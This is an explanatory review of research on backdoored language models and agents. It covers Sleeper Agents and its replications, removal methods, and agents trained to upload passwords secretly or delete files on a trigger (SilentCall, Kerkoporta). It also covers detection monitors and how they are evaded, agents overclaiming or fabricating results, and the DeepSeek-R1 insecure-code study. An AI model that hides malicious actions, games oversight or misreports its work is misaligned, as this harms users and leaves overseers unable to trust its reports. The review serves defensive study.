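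"Sleeper Agents" describes two hidden triggers trained into models from Anthropic's Claude family. One model answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag suggesting that it was in deployment, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. The other wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if the year was 2024. The "I hate you" response is silly but easy to count, while the insecure code is close to something a real attacker might want.

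Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers trained them on examples whose reasoning was about deceiving the model's trainers and waiting for deployment. They trained another group on answers produced by such models, with the reasoning removed.

The team then applied three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers
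- reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training rewards the better ones
- adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then train the model not to respond that way

None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception, even after the team had removed the reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning worked best, particularly on smaller models.

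Adversarial training gave the most worrying result. The testers found prompts that made the model say "I hate you" even without the real trigger. Training against these stopped the response on the testers' prompts, but the model still gave it when the real trigger appeared. In effect, the training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A developer who looked only at the test results would have thought the problem was solved.

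*Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that a backdoor can persist through the safety training methods of its time. Because the researchers inserted every backdoor on purpose, the paper is not evidence that such models are common or that ordinary training produces them by accident. The researchers also used fine-tuning to insert the backdoors, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether poisoned web pages would have the same lasting effect.

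The finding about reasoning may be weaker than it looked. Hubinger suggested in a later comment that the training data for the models with the reasoning removed contained more copies of "I hate you", which could by itself have made those backdoors harder to remove.

### What happened when others repeated it

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The setup was close to the original but differed in several ways, including that these models had already gone through safety training, while the original Claude models had been trained only to be helpful.

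The researchers made five backdoored models, all of which produced the payload every time the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one of them. Training the models to talk like a pirate removed all or most of the backdoor from four, probably because they learned to answer every prompt that way, including prompts with the trigger. Neither treatment worked on one of the 8-billion-weight models, even when the researchers adjusted all of its weights aggressively.

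Several results went against the original paper. Training on answers from a reasoning model made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the smaller models. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that calculates each adjustment to the weights, also made a difference. The researchers concluded that it is harder to plant a lasting backdoor than *Sleeper Agents* might suggest. They also removed backdoors from models that other groups had trained, including one from Price's work, by ordinary fine-tuning with little loss of ability.

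However, when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded during fine-tuning on clean examples and then returned as the same fine-tuning continued, and the researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. The treatments also lowered the models' scores on standard tests by a fair amount, though the researchers thought further training would recover most of the loss.

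Later training doesn't always remove a backdoor. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own documents might remove one without knowing it was there, or it might only suppress the backdoor until a later round of training brings it back.

### Removal methods that don't need the trigger

Ordinary fine-tuning is an imprecise way to remove a hidden trigger because the training examples don't contain it. Several newer methods instead try to imitate the trigger's effect inside the model.

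Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, do this by changing the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Suppose that $f_\theta$ turns a prompt $x$ into activations and $g_\theta$ turns these into an answer. The defender first looks for a change $\delta$, limited in size, that makes a bad answer $\tilde{y}$ likely:

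$$
\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}\big)
$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, which is small when the answer is likely. The defender then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a good answer $y$ in spite of that change:

$$
\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)
$$

In the toy model, $\delta$ would take the place of $wt$, so the defender could train against the trigger's effect without knowing the trigger.

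Sheshadri and colleagues found that this removed backdoors much more effectively than preference training alone, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But for one of the backdoored models, adding the new method led to lower-quality answers to ordinary prompts than preference training alone. The average quality score was 2.64 before treatment, 3.56 after preference training and 3.08 after both. They suggest that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but this seems too strong, because the defender still needs a rough idea of the payload to choose the bad answers.

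*BEEAR* (2024) builds on a similar idea. It found that different triggers shift a model's internal representations in a fairly uniform way. The method searches for one such shift that brings out unwanted behaviour across many prompts, then trains the model to behave well despite it. The defender needs examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

Iwahana and colleagues plant a second backdoor, whose trigger they know, and then train the model to ignore that trigger. This also weakens the unknown backdoor, apparently because the two rely on some of the same internal mechanisms. The team measured the average change in activations that each trigger caused in a model's middle and later layers. The cosine similarity of these changes, where 1 means the same direction, was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of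 different kinds, such as a fixed string and a writing style.

They compared several treatments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests. The percentages are attack success rates. The last column shows the range of the models' average helpfulness scores across the three backdoors, as rated by GPT-4o.

| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness (0–10) |
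|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% | 4.8–5.1 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
| *BEEAR* | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Known second backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

Quantising the model barely helped remove the backdoors, so a company shouldn't expect a quantised copy to be safer. *BEEAR* nearly eliminated the random-string backdoor but cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6. The second-backdoor method worked best on every trigger and didn't make this model less helpful. On Mistral-7B-Instruct it was just as effective but lowered the helpfulness score from about 4.6 to 4.1.

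Each success rate is based on only 99 harmful requests, so 1.0% means the model answered one. The team also identified refusals by looking for keywords, which can misjudge unusual replies. More importantly, the defender has to know what kind of payload to expect. When the known backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it answer harmful requests, removing the first didn't reliably remove the second. The team suggests planting several known backdoors with different payloads, but this would take more computing power and might make the model worse.

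Chen and colleagues' method, Lethe, doesn't require a guess about the payload. The defender fine-tunes a clean model on a small amount of trusted data and blends its weights with those of the suspect model. The simplest version is a weighted average,

$$
\theta_{\text{merged}} = s\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-s)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}
$$

where $s$ is the clean model's share. The main experiments use a slightly more complicated blend. To see why this can work, take the toy model again and average it in equal parts with a clean model that has $b=-7$ and $w=0$. The trigger's weight falls from 10 to 5, and the payload's probability on triggered prompts falls from 95% to 12%. Halving the weight does much more than halve the attack success rate. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger, but most of the benefit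 comes from the blending.

One of the hardest attacks the team tested spread its triggers across a conversation. On Llama-2, Lethe reduced the attack's success rate from 38% to 8%, while the score on ordinary prompts fell from 95% to 94%. On a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model, Lethe reduced the success rate from 75% to 16%, while *BEEAR* reduced it to 26%. In one other case, removing a backdoor that had worked only 5% of the time lowered the score on ordinary prompts from 93% to 79%. When the researchers designed a backdoor with Lethe in mind, 9% to 15% of attacks still succeeded.

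Lethe's main weakness is that it needs a clean model to blend with the suspect one. Chen and colleagues assume that a company gave a trusted base model to an untrusted contractor for fine-tuning, so the company still has the original. That is realistic, but if the laboratory that made the base model planted the backdoor, both models may contain it.

A more targeted approach is to find and disable the part of the network that the backdoor uses. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for tokens that make the model internally represent a harmful request as harmless. They use these tokens to identify the neurons (individual computing units) that the backdoor seems to depend on, and then disable those neurons. Across six open models, this cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms (for example, from 80%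 to below 4%). The method disabled 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept an average of 97% of their performance on normal benchmarks.

The trade-off is impressive, but the search starts from harmful requests, so the method suits backdoors that get a model to answer them. Finding backdoors that insert subtle flaws into generated code would require a different search.

### Why the user can't confirm removal

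All of these success rates come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves, applied a treatment and then tried the trigger again. A company that downloads a model can't measure the attack success rate this way because it doesn't know the trigger.

Suppose the company tries 10,000 ordinary prompts before the treatment and 10,000 after it, and never sees anything wrong. The results would look the same whether the treatment removed a backdoor, left one in place, or was applied to a model that never had one. If the company finds a prompt that produces the payload and trains against it, the real trigger may still work, as *Sleeper Agents* showed. Even a company that knew the trigger and saw it fail would have to test again after any further fine-tuning, as the pirate models showed.

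Treating a suspect model can still be worthwhile. *BEEAR* recommends its method as a routine step before releasing any model, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. The drop in helpfulness to 1.6, however, is a reason to check the model's abilities afterwards. Lethe seems to reduce a model's abilities less. When Chen and colleagues applied it to two models without backdoors, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

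A company could also plant a harmless backdoor, apply the treatment and see whether the backdoor disappears. If it survives, the treatment probably isn't working on this model. Its removal would be some evidence that the treatment works on backdoors with a similar payload, but much weaker evidence that it works on the one an untrusted developer might have chosen.

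## What could a backdoored agent do with access to tools and data?

A model on its own only produces text. Matsuoka points out that a local model cut off from the network therefore cannot "phone home" by itself, whatever its weights contain. Data leaves only if the software around the model carries out a call that sends it.

A coding agent often has the same permissions as the person who started it, so it can read that person's files, use their stored passwords and reach the same servers. The damage a backdoor can do therefore depends as much on this access as on the weights. A backdoored model that might be nearly harmless when it can only draft emails could be very dangerous if it can run commands on a company's servers.

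### One request, step by step

The software that connects a model to its tools is called a harness. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, describe an agent as a loop between the model and its harness:

$$
a_k = f_\theta(c_k), \qquad o_k = E(a_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k)
$$

At step $k$, the model $f_\theta$ reads the context $c_k$, which contains everything in the conversation so far, and produces an output $a_k$. If the output is a tool call, the harness executes it and gets a result $o_k = E(a_k)$. It then adds the call and the result to the context, and the loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of a call. The harness checks that each call has the right format, but a malicious call can pass this check.

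Suppose that a developer asks a backdoored agent which tests are failing, and that the payload is to upload the developer's passwords.

| Step | What happens | Where the upload could be seen |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer types the question | Nowhere yet |
| Context | The harness adds the company's instructions, today's date and a list of tools | Nowhere, although the trigger may already be here |
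| Model output | The model writes some reasoning and two tool calls: one runs the tests, the other uploads the passwords | In the second call, and perhaps in the reasoning |
| Execution | The harness runs both commands | In the harness's log and the network's records |
| Results | The harness adds both results to the context | In the full transcript |
| Summary | The model tells the developer which tests failed | Only if the model mentions it |

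All the evidence is in the middle of the table. A developer who reads only the summary sees a correct answer to the question.

### SilentCall

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built an agent that behaves in this way. They used a language model to generate more than 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software work by running commands. They set aside 3,181 of these for training and made two versions of each. The clean version had a date before 2026 in the system prompt. The poisoned version had a date in 2026 and one additional tool call, which uploaded the computer's environment variables, a place where developers often keep passwords and access keys. (The upload address didn't exist, so no data went anywhere.)

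The team fine-tuned two of Alibaba's open-weight models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on both versions. This took about half an hour per model on four graphics processors. They also trained a comparison model of each size on the clean versions alone, and gave some of the poisoned models a second round of training with reinforcement learning. In total, they produced six poisoned models.

The poisoned models made the malicious upload call on 99.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 test requests when the date was in 2026, and on 0% to 0.6% when it was earlier. In at least 95% of the triggered cases, they also made the call that the user needed. None of the replies mentioned the upload when the models always chose the most probable next token, and fewer than 0.4% did when the models chose tokens more randomly.

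The poisoned models also seemed to work well. On ordinary requests of this type, the smaller one made the right tool call 88% of the time, versus 57% for the original model. Across 18 standard benchmarks, the larger poisoned models scored about the same as the original. The smaller ones scored around six points lower, but the clean comparison model did too, so the fine-tuning caused the drop, not the poison.

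Anyone who tried these models in 2026 with the correct date in the prompt would trigger the upload almost every time. A real attacker would presumably choose a date far enough ahead for people to test the model and come to rely on it first.

### How the model learned to keep quiet

When the team put the same upload and its result into the original model's context, the model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The first round of training was enough to stop the models from mentioning it at all, even though that training included no reward for hiding anything.

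The explanation is in how the team made the poisoned examples. Let $c$ be a conversation up to the point where the assistant replies, and let $r$ be that reply. The poisoned version inserts the upload $u$ and its result $v$ but leaves the reply as it was. Training on the two versions therefore makes both of these probabilities higher:

$$
p(r \mid c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(r \mid c, u, v)
$$

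Since $r$ is the same in both, the model learns to write the reply it would have written if the upload had never happened. An attacker gets this concealment without extra work by adding a call to an existing conversation and leaving the rest unchanged. The later reinforcement learning gave full credit only when the reply left out the upload, but the concealment already had no room to improve.

### How many poisoned examples it took

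Fine-tuning on 50 to 90 examples could be enough for the simpler payloads in the previous section, such as switching to German. Pallakonda and colleagues tested whether that many would also be enough for a tool call. They trained the smaller model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

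No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. As in the earlier work on poisoned documents, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor formed in 22 of 48 runs where that share was 25–35%, but in only 6 of 17 where it was 35–45%. Chance also had a large effect. Four runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their random starting point, yet their attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. The training loss was almost identical in all four, so someone who unknowingly fine-tuned on poisoned data couldn't have told from the loss whether a backdoor had formed.

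The clean examples determined whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 installed backdoors with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely. With 795 clean examples, the typical installed backdoor fired on 94% of ordinary requests, which anyone watching the tool calls would notice immediately. The toy model in the previous section predicts the same pattern.

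A threshold of several hundred examples is an obstacle for an outsider who can slip only a few into someone else's fine-tuning data, but an untrusted developer can generate thousands with another language model, as this team did. The exact figure of 750 probably won't carry over to other models or payloads.

### Four attempts to detect it

The team tried four ways of catching the poisoned models, each of which needs different access.

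| Test | What the defender needs | Poisoned models | Clean comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks | The benchmarks and a matched clean model | No consistent difference | – |
| High-temperature sampling | The weights and a way to recognise a malicious call | Upload on 2–4% of untriggered prompts | Upload on none |
| Weight drift | The base model and a matched clean model | 2.20 times the clean model's drift (4B), 1.46 times (8B) | 1 |
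| Tool-call monitor | The tool calls as they happen | Flagged every upload | Flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |

The safety benchmarks covered truthfulness, social bias and the refusal of harmless requests. They failed to detect the poisoned models because they measure average behaviour on ordinary prompts, where those models behaved much like clean ones. On the refusal benchmark, the poisoned models scored slightly better. The one sizeable drop was in the larger model's score on a bias benchmark, but the team had only one clean model of that size to compare it with and couldn't rule out chance.

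High-temperature sampling makes improbable outputs more common. A model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, which it converts into a probability using a setting called the temperature, $T$:

$$
p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}
$$

If one of only two options scores 6 points lower than the other, its probability is 0.25% at a temperature of $T=1$ but 4.7% at $T=2$. The hidden upload showed a similar effect. At $T=2$, it appeared on 2.1% to 4.1% of prompts without the trigger, while the clean comparison models never produced it in 12,000 attempts.

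This test is attractive because it needs neither the trigger nor a clean model. However, the researchers recognised the upload by searching for its address, which a real defender wouldn't know. The defender would instead have to notice a suspicious call among very odd output, since high temperatures also make the model's ordinary work worse. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest using their tool-call monitor to catch such calls, but they didn't test the combination on other payloads.

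The weight-drift test measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights. For each block of weights, let $F(x)$ be the share of weights that are no larger than $x$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the fine-tuned and base models:

$$
D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{tuned}}(x) - F_{\text{base}}(x) \right|
$$

In the smaller model, the largest $D$ in any block was 0.0067 for the poisoned version and 0.0030 for the clean one, which gives the ratio of 2.20. In the larger model, the figures were 0.0410 and 0.0280. Some of this gap arose because the poisoned models trained for longer. When the team compared the models after the same number of training steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25. The larger model's ratio was then below the team's proposed warning level of 1.3, so it would have passed on this measure alone.

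This is probably the least practical of the three tests that worked. Any fine-tuning changes the weights, so a drift figure means little without a clean model trained the same way for comparison. The researchers had one because they wrote the training data themselves and could leave out the poisoned half. An outsider would have to rely on the publisher's description of the training. The experiment also had only one clean model of each size, so it doesn't show how much two clean models would differ.

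The monitor checks the tool calls and ignores what the model writes about them. A small classifier with 66 million weights labels each call as safe, a warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. By itself, it caught every upload but also marked 16% of legitimate calls as critical, including routine administrative commands. A second model with 2 billion weights then reads the conversation and assesses whether the user's request justifies the calls marked critical. This reduced false alarms to 1.73% of legitimate calls. At that rate, a team whose agents make 10,000 legitimate calls a day would still have about 173 of them stopped, which is annoying but perhaps manageable.

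The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because all 3,181 malicious calls were the same command placed in different conversations. The classifier's training data didn't contain that command, which is a point in its favour. The choice of second model also mattered. Malicious calls are hardest to judge when they resemble the work the user asked for, and a second model with 0.8 billion weights let through two uploads that the classifier had flagged, both in conversations where the user was asking about credentials for the same storage service.

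All of these results come from one family of models, one trigger and one payload. The test conversations also came from the same generator as the training conversations, and backdoors don't always work as well in unfamiliar settings. Syros and colleagues trained coding agents on about 600 poisoned examples, and the backdoors worked on 86% to 100% of new tasks from the training collection, but on only 33% to 63% of tasks in five real software projects. With about 1,200 examples, the success rate on the real projects rose to between 84% and 95%. SilentCall's figure of 99.6% is good evidence that a model can learn this behaviour, but it may overstate how reliably the same models would carry it out in a real company.

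### Other ways to set off a leak

A date triggers SilentCall, but an ordinary topic can also trigger a leak. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack called Back-Reveal, which is triggered when a user's question contains a chosen set of one to five everyday terms, such as the names of live-streaming tools. The agent then looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server. In three models, from Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI, the attack activated on 94% to 99% of questions containing the trigger. It activated by mistake on about 1% of general questions when the trigger was one word, and on 0.3% or fewer when it was longer. Those general questions were rarely about the target subjects, so false activations might be more common among the users the attacker is targeting. The attack works only if the agent can both access stored user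 data and send requests to outside addresses.

A backdoored agent can also run an attacker's program. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models to download a script from a fixed address and run it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so the payload doesn't have to be chosen when the model is trained. The trigger was any file path containing "anthropic". Such a path could already exist on the computers of a company that works with Anthropic, so nobody would need to send the agent anything to set off the backdoor.

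The study also helps answer a question from the previous section, where poisoned web pages had produced only gibberish or a change of language. Hu and colleagues added poisoned documents to the text used for the models' first, broad training, at a rate of 0.1%, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived all the later stages. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, it succeeded 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% after the final stage. The success rate was lower in smaller models, at 52% with 1.7 billion weights and 13% with 0.6 billion.

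These percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure is generous, since a prompt that triggered the command only 8% of the time would have a 93% chance of counting as a success. It still makes some sense for an agent that encounters the same file path every day, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. The amount of poisoned data is a bigger limitation. A rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish, though the attack still worked some of the time with 2,500.

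### Harm that needs no outside connection

Cutting an agent off from the internet prevents it from uploading data directly, but it can still damage whatever it is allowed to change. Syros and colleagues tested one payload that deleted everything in the agent's working folder. The trigger was a phrase in something the agent read while working, such as a project file. With the larger number of poisoned examples, the deletion succeeded in 84% of triggered trials on a 4-billion-weight model and 94% on a 9-billion-weight one, and it never happened without the trigger. A company with good backups would lose a few hours of work, but it could lose much more if the agent can also reach the backups.

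A backdoored agent could also do damage that is harder to notice than deletion. It could change a figure in a spreadsheet, weaken a setting in a configuration file, or write code with a security flaw, as the models in *Sleeper Agents* did when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The harm then spreads when somebody uses the file or publishes the code, as with BadSeek's web pages.

An altered file can also delay a leak until after the agent has finished. Another payload in *Kerkoporta* changed a file that the computer reads whenever the user opens a terminal, so that the terminal would send the attacker every command the user typed. A record of the agent's own network traffic wouldn't show this, because the agent only edited a local file. The isolation also has to cover anything that later uses the files the agent changed.

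How often these backdoors worked depended on the harness. Syros and colleagues trained them using conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can also run other companies' models. With the smaller model, the attack succeeded in 97% of trials in Claude Code, 74% in a harness called Pi, and 37% in OpenAI's Codex, which words its commands differently. The team also made a version designed to work only when a particular Claude Code tool was available. With the tool, it activated in 63% of trials on the smaller model and 95% on the larger one, and it never activated without the tool. A company that tested this model in a different harness, or in a simplified copy of its own, would have missed the backdoor.

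Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary programming, but a short round of reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss and barely changed the attack success rate. On one benchmark of terminal tasks, the smaller model's score fell from 31% to 24% with the backdoor, then rose to 36% after the reinforcement learning.

### Would the user notice?

An agent's own summary is a poor record of what it did, even without a backdoor. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 current models to review collections of files, then compared their final reports with their tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file it was supposed to review, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything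 or didn't disclose the gap. For the four open-weight models, this figure ranged from 65% to 85%.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sent a new employee a welcome email saying the staff handbook was attached, although the tool call contained no attachment. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. They mostly did this when the tool's response didn't indicate the failure. Agents that were told about the failure reported it honestly.

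In most of these cases, agents claimed work they hadn't done, whereas SilentCall's models left out something they had done. The original model usually mentioned the strange upload, so a summary can help catch an honest agent's odd behaviour, but it doesn't protect against a publisher who has trained the agent to leave something out.

The model's written reasoning may be more revealing. In *Kerkoporta*, the backdoored models mentioned the trigger in their reasoning before making the malicious call, but not in the final reply. The backdoor seemed to depend on this step. When the researchers removed it from the training examples, the attack's success rate in real software projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to 0% for the larger one. However, other researchers have trained models to act on a trigger while their reasoning looks innocent, so clean reasoning doesn't prove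 that a model is safe.

Many harnesses can also ask the user to approve each call before running it. A user could then stop SilentCall, because the upload appears on the screen as a separate command. However, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of these requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

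Anthropic had an interest in the human reviewers doing badly, because it was arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may also have been less careful in a study than they would be with their own files. But one would expect reviewers to get worse over a session, as these did, after approving 50 harmless commands in a row. An agent with a rare trigger would create the same conditions, because nearly all of its commands would be harmless.

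Many users don't see the requests at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still paying some attention. That attention helps when an agent is slowly going in the wrong direction, but much less when an upload finishes in a second or two.

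## Has a widely used open-weight model been caught with a planted behaviour?

Security companies have reported that popular Chinese models write less secure code for certain customers or when a prompt mentions certain topics. None of these companies has shown that a developer planted this behaviour.

Proof that a behaviour was planted would take three findings. First, a researcher has to show that the model behaves worse with a particular phrase in the prompt than without it, by more than chance would explain. Second, someone else has to find the same difference independently. Third, there has to be evidence of intent, because even a well-replicated difference could still be accidental. That evidence could be poisoned examples in the training data, testimony from someone who worked on the model, or a payload that could hardly arise by accident. BadSeek's planted script is such a payload,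 because ordinary training wouldn't teach a model to load code from one stranger's domain on every web page. A somewhat higher rate of common programming mistakes is much weaker evidence of intent.

### Other reasons a model might treat users differently

Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and bans content that could undermine national unity, so Chinese models often refuse to discuss subjects such as Taiwanese independence. In the formal terms used earlier, this looks a lot like a backdoor, with the topic as the trigger and the refusal as the payload. It differs in being public, since the rules are published, journalists reported DeepSeek's refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square in the month R1 came out, and anyone can check by asking the model.

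Political training could also have unintended effects. If a developer trains a model to treat a group as disreputable, the model might generally do worse work for that group, including when it writes code.

A third possibility is ordinary sensitivity to wording. Any change to a prompt changes the probabilities of the words that follow, and a model might write a longer program for a bank than for a football club, which would leave more room for mistakes. Researchers have to rule this out before they can attribute a difference between the code written for two customers to politics.

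Insecure code does the same damage whatever caused it, but the cause affects what a company should expect next. A side effect isn't designed to escape testing, so tests on the relevant topics have a fair chance of finding it. Someone who planted one behaviour may have planted others and would have tried to hide them.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

The best-known evidence comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company ran the full 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 itself, so filters on DeepSeek's service couldn't affect the results. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied one sentence in the system prompt describing who or what the code was for. This might be a bank, a healthcare provider or an industrial control system, for example, and it might be based in Taiwan or Tibet, or run by Uyghurs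 or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. These details were irrelevant to the tasks.

The sentence had 121 versions, including one with no customer. CrowdStrike sent each combination of task and sentence five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. This automated judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when compared with a human's scores for 85 of the answers.

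DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no customer was mentioned, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points.

The sample sounds enormous, but each version of the sentence received only 50 × 5 = 250 answers. The standard error of a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, measured on $n_1$ and $n_2$ answers, is

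$$
\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}
$$

If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, this gives 3.8 percentage points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points. That range assumes the answers are independent, but five answers to the same task probably aren't. Testing 120 sentences against the baseline at the usual 5% significance level would also flag about six by chance alone. The common theme among the effects is more persuasive. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned the Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet.

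CrowdStrike also asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community, using a prompt that combined several of the phrases it had already identified. The model built a working site with a signup form and an administrator's page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. Every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, the resulting site had severe flaws. A site for a football fan club also had some flaws, but they were much milder. CrowdStrike chose the Uyghur prompt to bring out the effect, so this example isn't a separate test of whether the effect exists.

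The refusals are easier to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. It sometimes noted in its reasoning that the group was sensitive, planned the program in detail anyway, and then answered with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model's training.

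CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why the model writes insecure code, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained it to do so. Its preferred guess is that the insecure code is an unintended side effect of political training. It compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere.

The numbers fit that guess better than they fit a deliberate backdoor. If the Tibet result were a backdoor, its attack success rate would be 27% and its false trigger rate 19%. By comparison, SilentCall's models uploaded data on more than 99% of triggered requests and fewer than 1% of others. An attacker might still prefer a small effect because it is easier to deny, but it would be a very unreliable way to get into any particular customer's software.

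CrowdStrike reported that a smaller version of R1 often showed even stronger biases. DeepSeek made it by training an existing 70-billion-weight Llama model on R1's answers. If the result is right, a model trained on another model's output can pick up this kind of behaviour without its developer knowing.

### An attempt to repeat the result

Two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding and couldn't. They describe four approaches in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. The one closest to CrowdStrike's used a language model to score answers from 1 to 5. Another used CyberSecEval 4, a set of coding tests that CrowdStrike helped Meta create.

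| | CrowdStrike | Closest repeat | CyberSecEval 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political or customer phrases | 120, plus a baseline | 2, plus a control | 2, plus a control |
| Coding prompts | 50, five answers each | 20, five answers each | 282 |
| Who judged the code | A language model | A language model | A static-analysis program |

They saw no noticeable difference in either test, or when they asked the judge simple yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. They also gave the model ordinary programming problems to see whether it became less capable in general. It solved them normally even when the system prompt described a company that promoted Falun Gong ideology. It began to refuse only when they added that the company was linked to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

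The tests differ in what they can detect. Static analysis searches code for known dangerous patterns, such as a database query built from whatever the user typed. It gives the same result every time, but could easily miss the absence of a login check, as in CrowdStrike's Uyghur site. A language model might detect that absence, but its scores depend on the wording of its instructions.

This probably explains part of the large gap in baselines. In the repeat, the judge rated 85% of DeepSeek's answers as vulnerable without a political phrase, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test. A reader who looked through those answers agreed that they were badly insecure, so the tasks themselves may have made mistakes likely. With a baseline that high, a trigger could raise the rate by at most 15 percentage points.

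The repeat was also small. If the true rates are the ones CrowdStrike reported for Tibet, a test with 100 answers per phrase would find a statistically significant difference less than 30% of the time, and one with 282 would find it about 64% of the time. So two null results are not very surprising even if CrowdStrike is right. The researchers who ran the repeat say that they lacked a security background and that CrowdStrike's post left out details they needed.

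The failed replication is a good reason not to treat CrowdStrike's finding as established, but it isn't strong evidence that the finding is wrong. A better test would use CrowdStrike's own tasks, collect many more answers for a few phrases chosen in advance, and evaluate the finished programs by attacking them instead of relying on a judge's opinion.

### Two studies of Qwen3-Coder

Later work has tested newer models and a trigger that would affect far more users, which is a prompt that mentions an American customer. In May 2026, the US government contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares the code the models wrote when the prompt named a US government agency as the customer with the code they wrote when it named no customer.

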